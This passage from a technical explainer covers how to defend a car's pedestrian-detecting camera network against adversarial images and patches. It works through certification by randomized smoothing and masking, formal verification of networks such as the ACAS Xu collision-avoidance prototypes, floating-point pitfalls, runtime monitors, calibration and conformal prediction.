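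The program makes many copies of the image and adds fresh random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The network classifies all the copies, and the most common answer wins. From the votes, the program then calculates a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. If p is above one half, no change smaller than the following radius can alter the true majority:

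radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a number of standard deviations.

The formula works because an attack that moves the image by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, and the old and new clouds overlap. The attack does the most damage if all the copies with other answers lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the shift. The winning probability then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than the radius.

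With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is about 1.16. A shift of 0.5 could then reduce the winning share from 99% to 91%, and a shift of 1.16 could reduce it to 50%. To show with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99, the program needs 299 copies that all get the same answer, by the same calculation as for encounters without a miss.

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this radius is small. Changing all 150,528 values by a single brightness step gives a distance of

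√150,528 × 1/255 ≈ 1.52

which is outside the radius, although nobody could see the change. Raising p to 0.999 would extend the radius to 1.55 and just cover it, but would take 2,995 unanimous copies. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels has 1,200 values, and changing each by 0.5 gives a distance of √1,200 × 0.5 ≈ 17.3, about 15 times the original radius. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) likewise observes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see.

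More noise would widen the radius if the network could still recognise the image, but a standard deviation of 0.5 is already half the range from black to white. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes how developers therefore often remove the noise with a diffusion model before classification. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), the diffusion model can estimate the noise incorrectly, so the classifier receives images unlike those it trained on. Researchers who trained the classifier to handle this certified 92.0% of images at a radius of 1.25, but these were handwritten digits. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used ImageNet photographs but tested only 250 of them, so its results have a sampling error of up to about ±6 percentage points.

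The certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. If the vote is "no pedestrian" when someone is there, the radius only shows that small changes won't correct the mistake. Processing 299 copies of each frame at 30 frames per second also takes almost 9,000 runs of the network per second, which would be hard for a car's computer.

### Guarantees against patches

Posters need a guarantee that limits the area of the change rather than its strength. *PatchCleanser* (2021) obtains one by covering parts of the image. The program moves a square mask over the image in overlapping positions, so that at least one position hides the whole patch wherever it is. *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the size required:

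mask width = patch width + step − 1

If the patch is 32 pixels wide and the mask moves in steps of 33 pixels, the mask must be 64 pixels wide, and 36 mask positions cover an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

The network classifies the image once under each mask. If all 36 answers agree, the program accepts that answer. If some differ, it takes each mask that produced a minority answer and adds every other mask to it in turn. A mask that has hidden the patch leaves only genuine pixels, so a second mask should not change the answer. The program therefore accepts a minority answer that stays the same under every second mask, and otherwise accepts the majority answer.

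To certify a test image, the developers check that the network gives the right answer under each mask alone and under all 630 pairs of masks. If it does, no patch of that size can change the program's answer, whatever is printed on it. *PatchCleanser* reports 83.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 62.1% certified accuracy for a patch covering 2% of the image, about the size in this example. Unlike a score under AutoAttack, the 62.1% cannot fall when someone invents a better attack using a patch of that size.

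The guarantee is harder to apply to a moving car because a sheet takes up more of the image as the car approaches. With the illustrative focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sheet 60 cm wide covers 60 pixels at 10 metres and 120 at 5 metres, so a mask sized for 10 metres is too small at 5. A larger mask can hide a distant pedestrian completely, and the network then no longer gives the right answer on the masked images. *CertMask* (2025), which needs fewer computations to certify an image, leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work.

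*ObjectSeeker* (2022) comes closer to the pedestrian problem because it protects object detectors against patches that hide objects. It draws horizontal and vertical lines across the image, blanks out one side of each line, runs the detector on what remains and combines the detections. If a line separates a poster from a pedestrian, one of these runs includes the whole person and none of the poster. The method doesn't require a known patch size. It helps less if the person is wearing the pattern, since any mask that removes the pattern also removes part of the person. The guarantee also doesn't cover posters that look like pedestrians, and combining detections from many runs makes false detections more likely.

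Some methods guarantee only an alarm when a patch has changed the network's answer. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, extend this guarantee to images that the network misclassifies even without a patch, which earlier methods could not certify. An alarm is easier to guarantee than a correct answer, but the car then needs a safe way to respond to it.

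### Filtering the input

A filter tries to remove the attacker's changes before the network receives the image. It may blur or compress the image, paint over suspicious regions, or add noise and then remove it with a diffusion model. Filters are attractive because they don't require retraining the network.

Defences that detect or filter altered inputs have a poor record against attacks adapted to them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting altered images. *CertMask* reports that patch defences without a guarantee often fail under stronger or adaptive attacks. *Auto-ART* describes work showing that earlier tests of diffusion filters, which had looked more promising, overstated their strength by computing the wrong gradients through the filter. Huang and colleagues also cite successful adaptive attacks on these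 filters.

At least one kind of filter has resisted attacks so far. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested filters that compress an image and reconstruct it with a neural network. One of them, Hyperprior, did well against ordinary attacks, but its accuracy collapsed when the testers replaced its unhelpful gradients with an approximation. Two filters that produce more realistic images kept most of their accuracy under the same attacks. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one group's attacks, which made only faint changes to images. It doesn't show that the filters would remove a poster, since a realistic reconstruction of a street might well include it.

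### Agreement over time and between sensors

The car can also wait to brake until it detects a pedestrian in several frames. For a poster that looks like a pedestrian in 20% of frames, requiring three detections in five frames instead of one reduces needless braking from 67% of the time to about 6%. But a pattern that hides a real pedestrian in 80% of frames then prevents braking 94% of the time instead of 33%. The stricter rule also delays braking by at least two frames.

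These figures assume that frames are independent, but an attacker can undermine that assumption with a pattern that works from many distances. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes SABER, an attack that places objects in a scene and works across camera viewpoints and time steps.

Agreement between sensors is harder to fake, though not impossible, because the attacker has to affect two physical measurements at once. Gupta and Passerone also describe the frustum attack, which places false lidar points where they match the camera image. Its developers tested it on five models that combine camera and lidar. Another attack used a single patch to hide people from both ordinary and infrared cameras. These results show that an adaptive attacker can defeat some sensor combinations. They don't show how often a consistency check would stop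 an ordinary poster, and none of them comes from testing a camera with a separate radar.

### Choosing a defence

The right defence depends mainly on what the attacker can reach.

| Threat | Defence to consider first |
|---|---|
| Someone alters images between the camera and the computer | Cryptographic checks on the connection |
| Someone submits faintly altered files, such as medical scans | Adversarial training, or smoothing if there is time for hundreds of runs |
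| A patch of known maximum size on a large, close object, as at a factory inspection station | A patch certificate |
| Someone copies a published pattern | Adversarial training, if its loss of ordinary accuracy is tolerable |
| Someone with a copy of the car designs a poster that hides pedestrians | A different kind of sensor that can brake on its own |
| Someone puts up a poster that looks like a pedestrian | Weaker braking when only the camera reports a person |

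A filter can be inexpensive to add to any of these, but the team shouldn't claim that it lowers the risk until testers have attacked the network and filter together.

For the braking car, the choice between a more robust network and another sensor comes down to simple arithmetic. Suppose a poster hides every pedestrian at a crossing from the camera, and the radar misses 1 in 100. Suppose also that adversarial training lets the camera detect 62% of them again. This is generous, because it borrows the best ImageNet score against faint changes and applies it to a poster. Even with independent misses, the car would still miss

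0.38 × 0.01 = 0.0038

or almost four times its target of 1 in 1,000. Now suppose the team leaves the network alone and adds a lidar that also misses 1 in 100, with 4% of its misses in common with the radar's. The radar and lidar together miss about 5 in 10,000, which meets the target even if the camera detects nobody.

The lidar would also help when low sun blinds the camera, which happens far more often than an attack. It would add false alarms, and an attacker could aim lasers at it, so the team has to allow for both. But as long as the lidar is affordable and fails for different reasons from the radar, it is a better use of the money than adversarial training.

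The case for a more robust network is stronger where no other sensor can supply the same information. Radar, for example, can't read the number on a speed limit sign. Even there, the team should first check whether a stored map can supply the limit, because a sticker on the sign doesn't change the map.

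## Proving properties of a network mathematically

When an attack on a network fails, a better one might still succeed. For some networks, a program called a verifier can prove that no harmful input exists within stated limits. Engineers also use verifiers to check properties unrelated to attacks, such as whether a collision-avoidance network ever reports "no conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead.

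### What a verifier proves

The engineer gives the verifier a trained network f, a set of inputs X and a condition on the output. The verifier then tries to prove that

for every input x in X, the output f(x) satisfies the condition

A verifier may find a proof that the condition holds for every input in X, or a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output breaks the condition. It may also run out of time before finding either. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

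A proof covers every input in X, including rare ones that a test could miss, so an attacker can't find an exception there. It also has no sampling error, unlike the votes in randomised smoothing.

But the proof covers only the network, and only for inputs in X. A proof about the braking car's camera network would not cover a worn brake pad or an image outside X.

### A network small enough to check by hand

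Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two units of the common type called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and it adds their results:

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = a + b

Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5. The quickest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value each part can take. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. Because 2 is more than 1.5, this method doesn't prove that the output stays within the limit.

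The true maximum is lower because a and b can't both be large. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, a is 1 but b is 0. Interval bounds don't capture this connection.

Splitting the problem into two cases proves that the output never exceeds 1. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then b is 0 and the output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, then a is 0 and the output is x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every possible input, so the requirement holds.

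### What full tools add

Many tools first try linear relaxation, which replaces the bend in each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both units gives

output ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, so this proves the same limit without any splitting. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the bends add up from layer to layer, so the bounds may become too loose to be useful.

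A branch-and-bound tool computes bounds for the whole problem and, if they are too loose to prove the requirement, splits the input region or the state of one unit into two cases. It drops each case that it can prove and splits the others again. Other tools use a general solver. A mixed-integer solver represents each unit's state, on or off, by a variable that must be 0 or 1. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for values that satisfy all the network's equations but violate the requirement. If no such values exist, the requirement holds.

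Each ReLU that could be either on or off doubles the number of possible cases, so n of them give 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In practice, bounds on the inputs to many units show whether they are on or off, which avoids splitting them into two cases. In the paper's experiments with 300-unit networks, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

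### The collision-avoidance networks

Those experiments used networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations in advance and stored it in a table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce it, which need less than 3 megabytes.

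Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to the left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. The system chooses among the 45 networks according to the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude.

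Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network also gives advice in all the situations between the simulated ones. Katz and colleagues wrote a verifier, Reluplex, which extends a standard method for solving linear equations and inequalities to handle ReLUs. It lets some units temporarily have impossible values, corrects them one by one, and considers a unit's two cases separately only after repeated corrections fail. The team used Reluplex to check ten properties.

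| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
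| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Advice is consistent in a specific region (three properties) | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| With large vertical separation, "weak left" is followed only by "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

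The reported times add up to about ten days. The counterexamples also needed interpretation. The property in the second row was too strict, and its 35 counterexamples were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample in the last row was a real disagreement with the original table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

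Reluplex took much longer to check larger input regions. For one input point, it took six seconds to prove that the advice stayed the same when each input value changed by at most 0.01, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

### Correct advice and aircraft that stay apart

Each of these properties concerns a single piece of advice. Even if the network always advises a turn when an intruder is directly ahead, the turn may come too late, or the advice a few seconds later may undo it. To show that the aircraft stay apart, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, in which the network's advice changes the aircraft's position and the new position becomes the network's next input.

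Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether the system could let a near collision happen. They made the generous assumptions that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice instantly, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. They started from every near collision, with the aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, and worked backwards one second at a time. If a path led back to a point outside the system's range of about 18 kilometres, the system could let that near collision happen.

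To make this manageable, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. This left a finite number of inputs, so they could run the network on each one. When they found a dangerous path, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding.

Within a minute, they found near collisions that also occurred with the original networks. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system advised a turn that brought it back in front of the intruder. In another, the advice changed from "weak left" to "strong right" seconds before the near collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input scale.

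Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a restricted case, in which the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, they found another near collision. The proof applies to the system with rounding, so a developer relying on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. It also checks distances only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second could pass through the 500-foot zone between checks, so the proof would have to cover those intervals before anyone relied on it.

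The backward search was still much better than random simulation at finding rare failures. When the aircraft's altitudes were converging, 150 million simulations produced only about seven near collisions, none with the aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

An earlier closed-loop proof covered a simpler, related system with smaller networks and one fixed speed for each aircraft. It took 227 hours of processor time, but the method could allow for sensor errors and slow pilots, which Bak and Tran left out. Neither result shows how often the finished ACAS Xu would fail. The networks were prototypes, and some of the near collisions may come from the table they approximate.

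### What current tools can solve

Developers compare their verifiers every year at VNN-COMP, an international competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 25 sets of problems, including aircraft maintenance, power grids, malware detection and image recognition. VNN-COMP scheduled its next edition for July 2026, so newer results may be available.

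The table shows some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

| Problem set | Weights in each network | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
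| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement since 2017, but the methods are also much better.

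The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every problem on VGG-16, the largest network, but some of those problems allowed only one pixel to change, which left few units undecided. The vision transformers were about 2,000 times smaller but contained operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95%. That figure overstates the technology's ability, because 1,080 of the problems concerned two tiny text classifiers with about 4,000 weights each. A problem also counts as solved when the tool finds a way to fool the network. On the traffic signs, it found 43 ways to do so and proved nothing. But the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets were harder than a random sample would be, because the winning team, which had proposed them, had removed the problems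 that a basic method could prove.

Some tools gave wrong answers. Under the strictest rule for accepting counterexamples, the organisers counted 55 wrong or unsupported answers from SobolBox, five from NeuralSAT and two from CORA. SobolBox relies on sampling and is not claimed to be sound, but the other two are meant to give proofs. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one in a million, the counts rose to 437, 17 and 20, and two more tools had errors. In one set of 50 problems, every problem had a hidden counterexample, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of the problems as proved and CORA reported 18. The winner had no known errors under either rule.

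### How rounding can break a proof

The organisers needed two rules because the same counterexample could break a requirement on one computer but not on another. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. Subtracting first, then adding the 1, gives 1. A car's processor may add a unit's inputs in a different order from the computer that ran the verifier.

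Many verifiers reason about an idealised network with exact arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that they should instead reason about the network people actually use, which rounds its calculations. Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and recalculated when it exceeded one in a million, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

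An attacker can exploit floating-point error to defeat verification. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes inputs that fooled a network even though a complete verifier had declared it robust to them. It also describes networks designed so that another verifier gave wrong results. A dishonest supplier could therefore sell a network with a false "proof".

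One remedy is to leave a margin. In the small example, the true maximum is 1 and the requirement is 1.5, so tiny rounding errors don't matter, but they could if the requirement were exactly 1. A verifier can also round every bound outwards, so that the true value always stays within them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines the more direct approach of checking the network's program code with its actual arithmetic. It offers 912 test programs, from single units to whole networks, and notes that earlier work had cast doubt on whether general software verifiers can handle such code.

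Proof checking guards against errors in the verifier. The verifier writes down every step of its proof, and a much simpler program checks them. For the small network, the proof would list the two cases and the inequality for each. The checker would confirm, in exact fractions, that the cases cover all inputs and that the inequalities hold. Engineers have to trust only the checker, which is short enough to review by hand. But proofs can be very long. Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits for the first ACAS Xu property alone. Kaulen and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Checking also doesn't help if the proof assumes exact arithmetic but the car uses rounded arithmetic.

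### Why nobody can state the pedestrian property

The braking team would like to prove that the camera network detects every pedestrian in the car's path. X would then have to be the set of all images that show such a pedestrian, and a verifier needs X to be defined exactly in terms of pixel values. Nobody can write such a definition, which is why the team trained a network.

The team can write a weaker property, called local robustness. It takes one image x₀ in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, and requires that

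for every image x that differs from x₀ by at most 1/255 in each pixel value, the network still detects the pedestrian

This proof rules out an attack that changes the pixels of that one image only slightly. It guarantees almost nothing about the next frame, a tenth of a second later, in which the edge of a dark coat has moved across a bright wall and changed some pixel values by half their range.

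The competition's vision problems show how far researchers have got beyond this. One set covers small camera movements instead of arbitrary pixel changes, but the movements are only about 0.01 millimetres, which a car at 50 km/h travels in less than a microsecond. Another set uses a simplified version of the object detector YOLO on images of 52 by 52 pixels, and requires that at least one predicted box still identifies the object after a faint change to the image.

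A third set comes closer to a meaningful requirement. Its designers trained an image generator to draw a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, with four more numbers that control the surroundings. They joined the generator to a network that estimates the distance from the image, so a verifier can check whether the estimate is close to the chosen distance for every setting within a given range. α,β-CROWN solved all 21 problems, which have only five inputs each. However, the proof covers only the images that the generator can draw. These may exclude a low sun or a wet lens, and it is hard to tell what else is missing.

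### Where proof is useful now

Verifiers work best on small networks whose inputs are a few physical quantities, because engineers can state the requirement in the same quantities. Suppose the company used a small network to turn the radar's distance and closing speed into a braking command. The team could try to prove that the network commands braking of at least 7 m/s² for every distance from 5 to 20 metres and every closing speed from 50 to 60 km/h. These numbers are illustrative. The proof would help a pedestrian only if the radar measured the distance correctly.

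For a simple rule like this, a safety cage that corrects the command during driving may take less work than a proof. Proof has a clearer advantage for properties that compare several inputs, because a cage that receives one input at a time can't check them. In the competition's aircraft maintenance problems, for example, some properties require the predicted remaining life to change in the right direction as the sensor readings change. Proof can also show before release that a network won't trigger its cage repeatedly.

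For the large camera network, the team can at best hope to prove local robustness around individual images. Such proofs can still be useful if the team picks the images at random from realistic encounters. If a verifier proved robustness for 950 of 1,000 such images, the team could estimate that faint changes of that size can't hide the pedestrian in about 95% of similar images, and a more effective attack would not lower that figure. The estimate would not cover the poster at the crossing, or a pedestrian the network misses without any attack.

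## Detecting during operation when the network cannot be trusted

On customers' roads, the invented car misses 14.5 encounters in 10,000, above its target of 10. Ten of those misses happen in low sun, when the camera is blind. The car would be safer if it could recognise this condition and slow down. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the car can rely on the network's output and triggers a fallback, such as slowing down, when it can't.

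### Why confidence can be high on unfamiliar inputs

The simplest monitor uses the confidence that the network reports with each answer. A network that sorts images into classes computes a score for each class and usually turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

probability of class i = e^(sᵢ) ÷ (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

These probabilities always add up to 1, and none of them stands for "something else". Suppose a network trained to recognize only three European traffic signs receives a photograph of a Chinese one and computes scores of 6, 1 and 0. It assigns the first European sign a probability of 99%. The scores show only which of the three signs fits best, so the probability can be high even when none of them fits well.

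Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network trained to tell cats from dogs does not need to learn what aeroplanes look like, so it may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the picture contains a feature that separates the two.

A network's confidence can rise as inputs become less like its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this for networks built from ReLU units in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data* (2019). Far enough from the training data, such a network is linear, so the gap between its scores grows in proportion to the distance. A gap of 2 between two classes gives 88% confidence, and a gap of 20 gives more than 99.9999%. Camera pixels have a limited range, so a real image can't go arbitrarily far in any direction,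 but the proof still shows that confidence doesn't measure how familiar an input is.

For the braking car, an image with nothing recognisable in it is more dangerous. If glare has washed out the scene, the network finds no pattern that suggests a pedestrian and may give a score of −6, which means a 0.25% probability that one is there. The car would then treat the road as almost certainly empty, although the camera can't see it.

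### What the main monitors measure

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among 1,000 answers given with 95% confidence, about 950 should be correct. If only 880 are, the network is overconfident by 7 percentage points. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that modern networks were often overconfident and that a simple correction called temperature scaling helped. It divides all the scores by a constant, which the developers choose using held-out data. With a constant of 2, a score of 4 becomes 2, and the probability falls from 98% to 88%. For one network on the CIFAR-100 photographs, temperature scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points.

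When there are only two classes, the correction leaves the images in the same order of confidence, so it does not help the monitor separate right answers from wrong ones. It only brings the confidence values closer to the network's actual accuracy. The correction also depends on the data used to choose the constant. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on ordinary test images did not guarantee good calibration after a distribution shift.

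Another kind of monitor measures how far an input lies from the training data. It usually compares features, the numbers that one of the network's last layers produces, because distances between raw pixels mean little. Moving a pedestrian slightly to the left changes many pixels but not the content of the scene. The monitor stores the features of the training images and raises an alarm if a new image lies too far from them. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, measures each difference against how much that feature normally varies, and also allows for features that vary together. With two unrelated features whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, an image that is 4 units from the average on both has a distance of

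√((4/1)² + (4/5)²) ≈ 4.1

Almost all of this comes from the first feature, where a difference of 4 is unusual. The method can fail because the network discards information irrelevant to its task, so the features of an unfamiliar object can be close to those of a familiar one.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, often from different random starting weights. If five networks give pedestrian probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 20% and 10%, their disagreement is a reason for caution. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles performed best on most of their measures when the data differed from the training data, and that about five networks could be enough. But five networks need about five times the computation, and they can all make the same mistake if they learned from the same images.

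Sensor-health checks can detect problems before the image reaches the network. A short conventional program can count overexposed pixels, measure sharpness, or check whether the camera has sent the same frame twice. It can also calculate from the date, time, position and heading whether the sun is low and straight ahead. Detecting some faults requires a second source of information. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a module that reports temperature in Celsius to a system that expects Fahrenheit. A reading of 30 is plausible in both, so a range check would accept it, but comparing it with another thermometer would reveal the error.

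Plausibility checks test whether the network's output is physically plausible. At 10 images a second, a person running at 8 m/s moves 0.8 metres between images, so a detected pedestrian whose position changes by 5 metres from one image to the next is probably an error. Someone 1.7 metres tall and 20 metres away should appear 85 pixels tall in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. These checks are good at exposing false detections and pedestrians who vanish in the middle of an open road. They do little to reveal a pedestrian the network never detected, because an empty road is also plausible.

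### Detection rate, false alarms and delay

Three numbers describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of cases with a problem in which the monitor raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a problem in which it raises an alarm. The delay is the time from the start of the problem to the alarm. All three depend on what counts as a problem, which could be low sun, an unfamiliar image or a wrong answer from the network.

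A false-alarm rate that looks small can be unusable in a car. At 10 images a second, the camera takes 36,000 images an hour, and a false-alarm rate of 1% gives

36,000 × 0.01 = 360 false alarms an hour

or one every ten seconds. To have only one in ten hours, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 360,000 images. Most alarms would also be false. If one image in 1,000 is really untrustworthy and the monitor detects 80% of those, only about 7% of its alarms are justified.

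The team can reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28 hours. But neighbouring images are nearly identical, and a reflection that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next two, so the actual improvement is much smaller. Waiting for two more images also adds 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres.

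Researchers often use the AUC, the measure also used for the sepsis models, to summarise how well a monitor's alarm scores separate problem cases from normal ones. A monitor with a high AUC can still miss many problems or raise many false alarms. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUC of 0.95 and a 1% false-alarm rate detects only half the problems. Detecting 80% would mean false alarms on about 7% of normal images, or roughly 2,500 an hour.

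### What a monitor does for the braking car

Low sun is easier to monitor than most problems because it lasts for minutes and has a known cause. Suppose, again for illustration, that the monitor recognises 80% of low-sun encounters in time for the car to fall back safely by slowing down enough to avoid hitting anyone.

| | Misses per 10,000 encounters, without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
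| Ordinary light | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Low sun | 10.0 | 10.0 × 0.2 = 2.0 |
| Total | 14.5 | 6.5 |

The car now meets its target of 10, and also the limit of 9 in 10,000 for detection failures. To stay within that limit, the monitor has to catch at least 55% of low-sun encounters.

The calculation assumes that the fallback always works. If the slower car still fails in 1 of 500 encounters, that adds 1.6 misses per 10,000 encounters, for a total of 8.1. The calculation also assumes that misses are as common in the encounters the monitor catches as in those it doesn't. If the 20% it doesn't catch include half of all the low-sun misses, the total is 9.5 and the car exceeds its detection limit again.

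Recognising the problem in time is demanding. Suppose the car turns a corner into the sun at 50 km/h, the monitor takes one second to confirm the problem, and the car then slows gently to 30 km/h at 2 m/s². The car travels about 45 metres before it reaches the lower speed. A monitor that recognises 95 of every 100 low-sun encounters, but 15 of them too late, is no more useful than one that recognises 80 promptly. Calculating the sun's position helps because the car can slow down before the turn.

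Checking the sun's position also reduces the effect of false alarms. If the car reacts to overexposed pixels only when the sun is low and ahead, those from a white lorry at noon no longer slow it down.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Every monitor needs a threshold, and conformal prediction can set one with a statistical guarantee. It produces a list of answers that remain possible instead of a single answer. The method works with any network and requires no retraining.

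The team takes, say, 999 labelled images of pedestrians that played no part in training. For each image, it calculates a calibration score:

score = 1 − probability the network gave to "pedestrian"

A high score means that the network did badly on that image. The team sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To keep at least 99% of pedestrians on the list, it uses the score in position

(999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990

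as the threshold. Suppose this score is 0.93. The program then keeps "pedestrian" on the list whenever the network gives it a probability of at least 7%. The team finds a threshold for "empty road" in the same way from images of empty roads, and suppose this one requires a probability of at least 60%. If the network gives a new image a 20% probability of containing a pedestrian, both answers stay on the list. The car should then treat the network as undecided and slow down.

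The guarantee comes from how the scores rank. If the new pedestrian image comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. In 990 of those places, it doesn't exceed the threshold, so "pedestrian" stays on the list with a probability of at least 99%. This holds even if the network's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor network lists both answers more often. A program that always lists both would satisfy the guarantee and be useless, so the team has to report how often the list contains only one answer as well as how often it contains the right one.

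Using separate thresholds for pedestrians and empty roads is important. If only 1% of images contain a pedestrian, a program that always answers "empty road" satisfies a 99% accuracy guarantee over all images but misses every pedestrian.

A guarantee for pedestrians as a group is still an average over conditions. Suppose the list includes "pedestrian" for 99.4% of those in ordinary light but only 60% of those in low sun. With 1% low sun in the calibration data, the average is

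0.99 × 0.994 + 0.01 × 0.60 ≈ 0.990

and the promise holds. On customers' roads, where low sun makes up 10%, the average falls to about 95.5%. The program now leaves 4.5% of pedestrians off the list instead of 1%. The mathematics is still correct, but the new images no longer come from the same source as the calibration images.

If the team knows how the conditions have changed, it can give calibration images from the more common conditions more weight, or calculate a separate threshold for low sun. Gibbs and Candès, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), proposed a method that doesn't require this knowledge. It adjusts the error rate α used to set the threshold after every result:

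new α = old α + γ × (target error rate − error)

"Error" is 1 if the list left out the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls the size of the adjustment. With a target of 0.01 and γ = 0.005, one error lowers α by 0.00495, which makes the lists longer. Raising α back to its old value takes 99 correct lists. These adjustments keep the long-run error rate near the target even as conditions change.

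The method suits forecasting, where the correct answer is known soon afterwards. An electricity company can check today's demand forecast against actual demand the next day. A car that drives past an undetected pedestrian usually gets no such correction. The method also can't prevent the first errors after conditions change.

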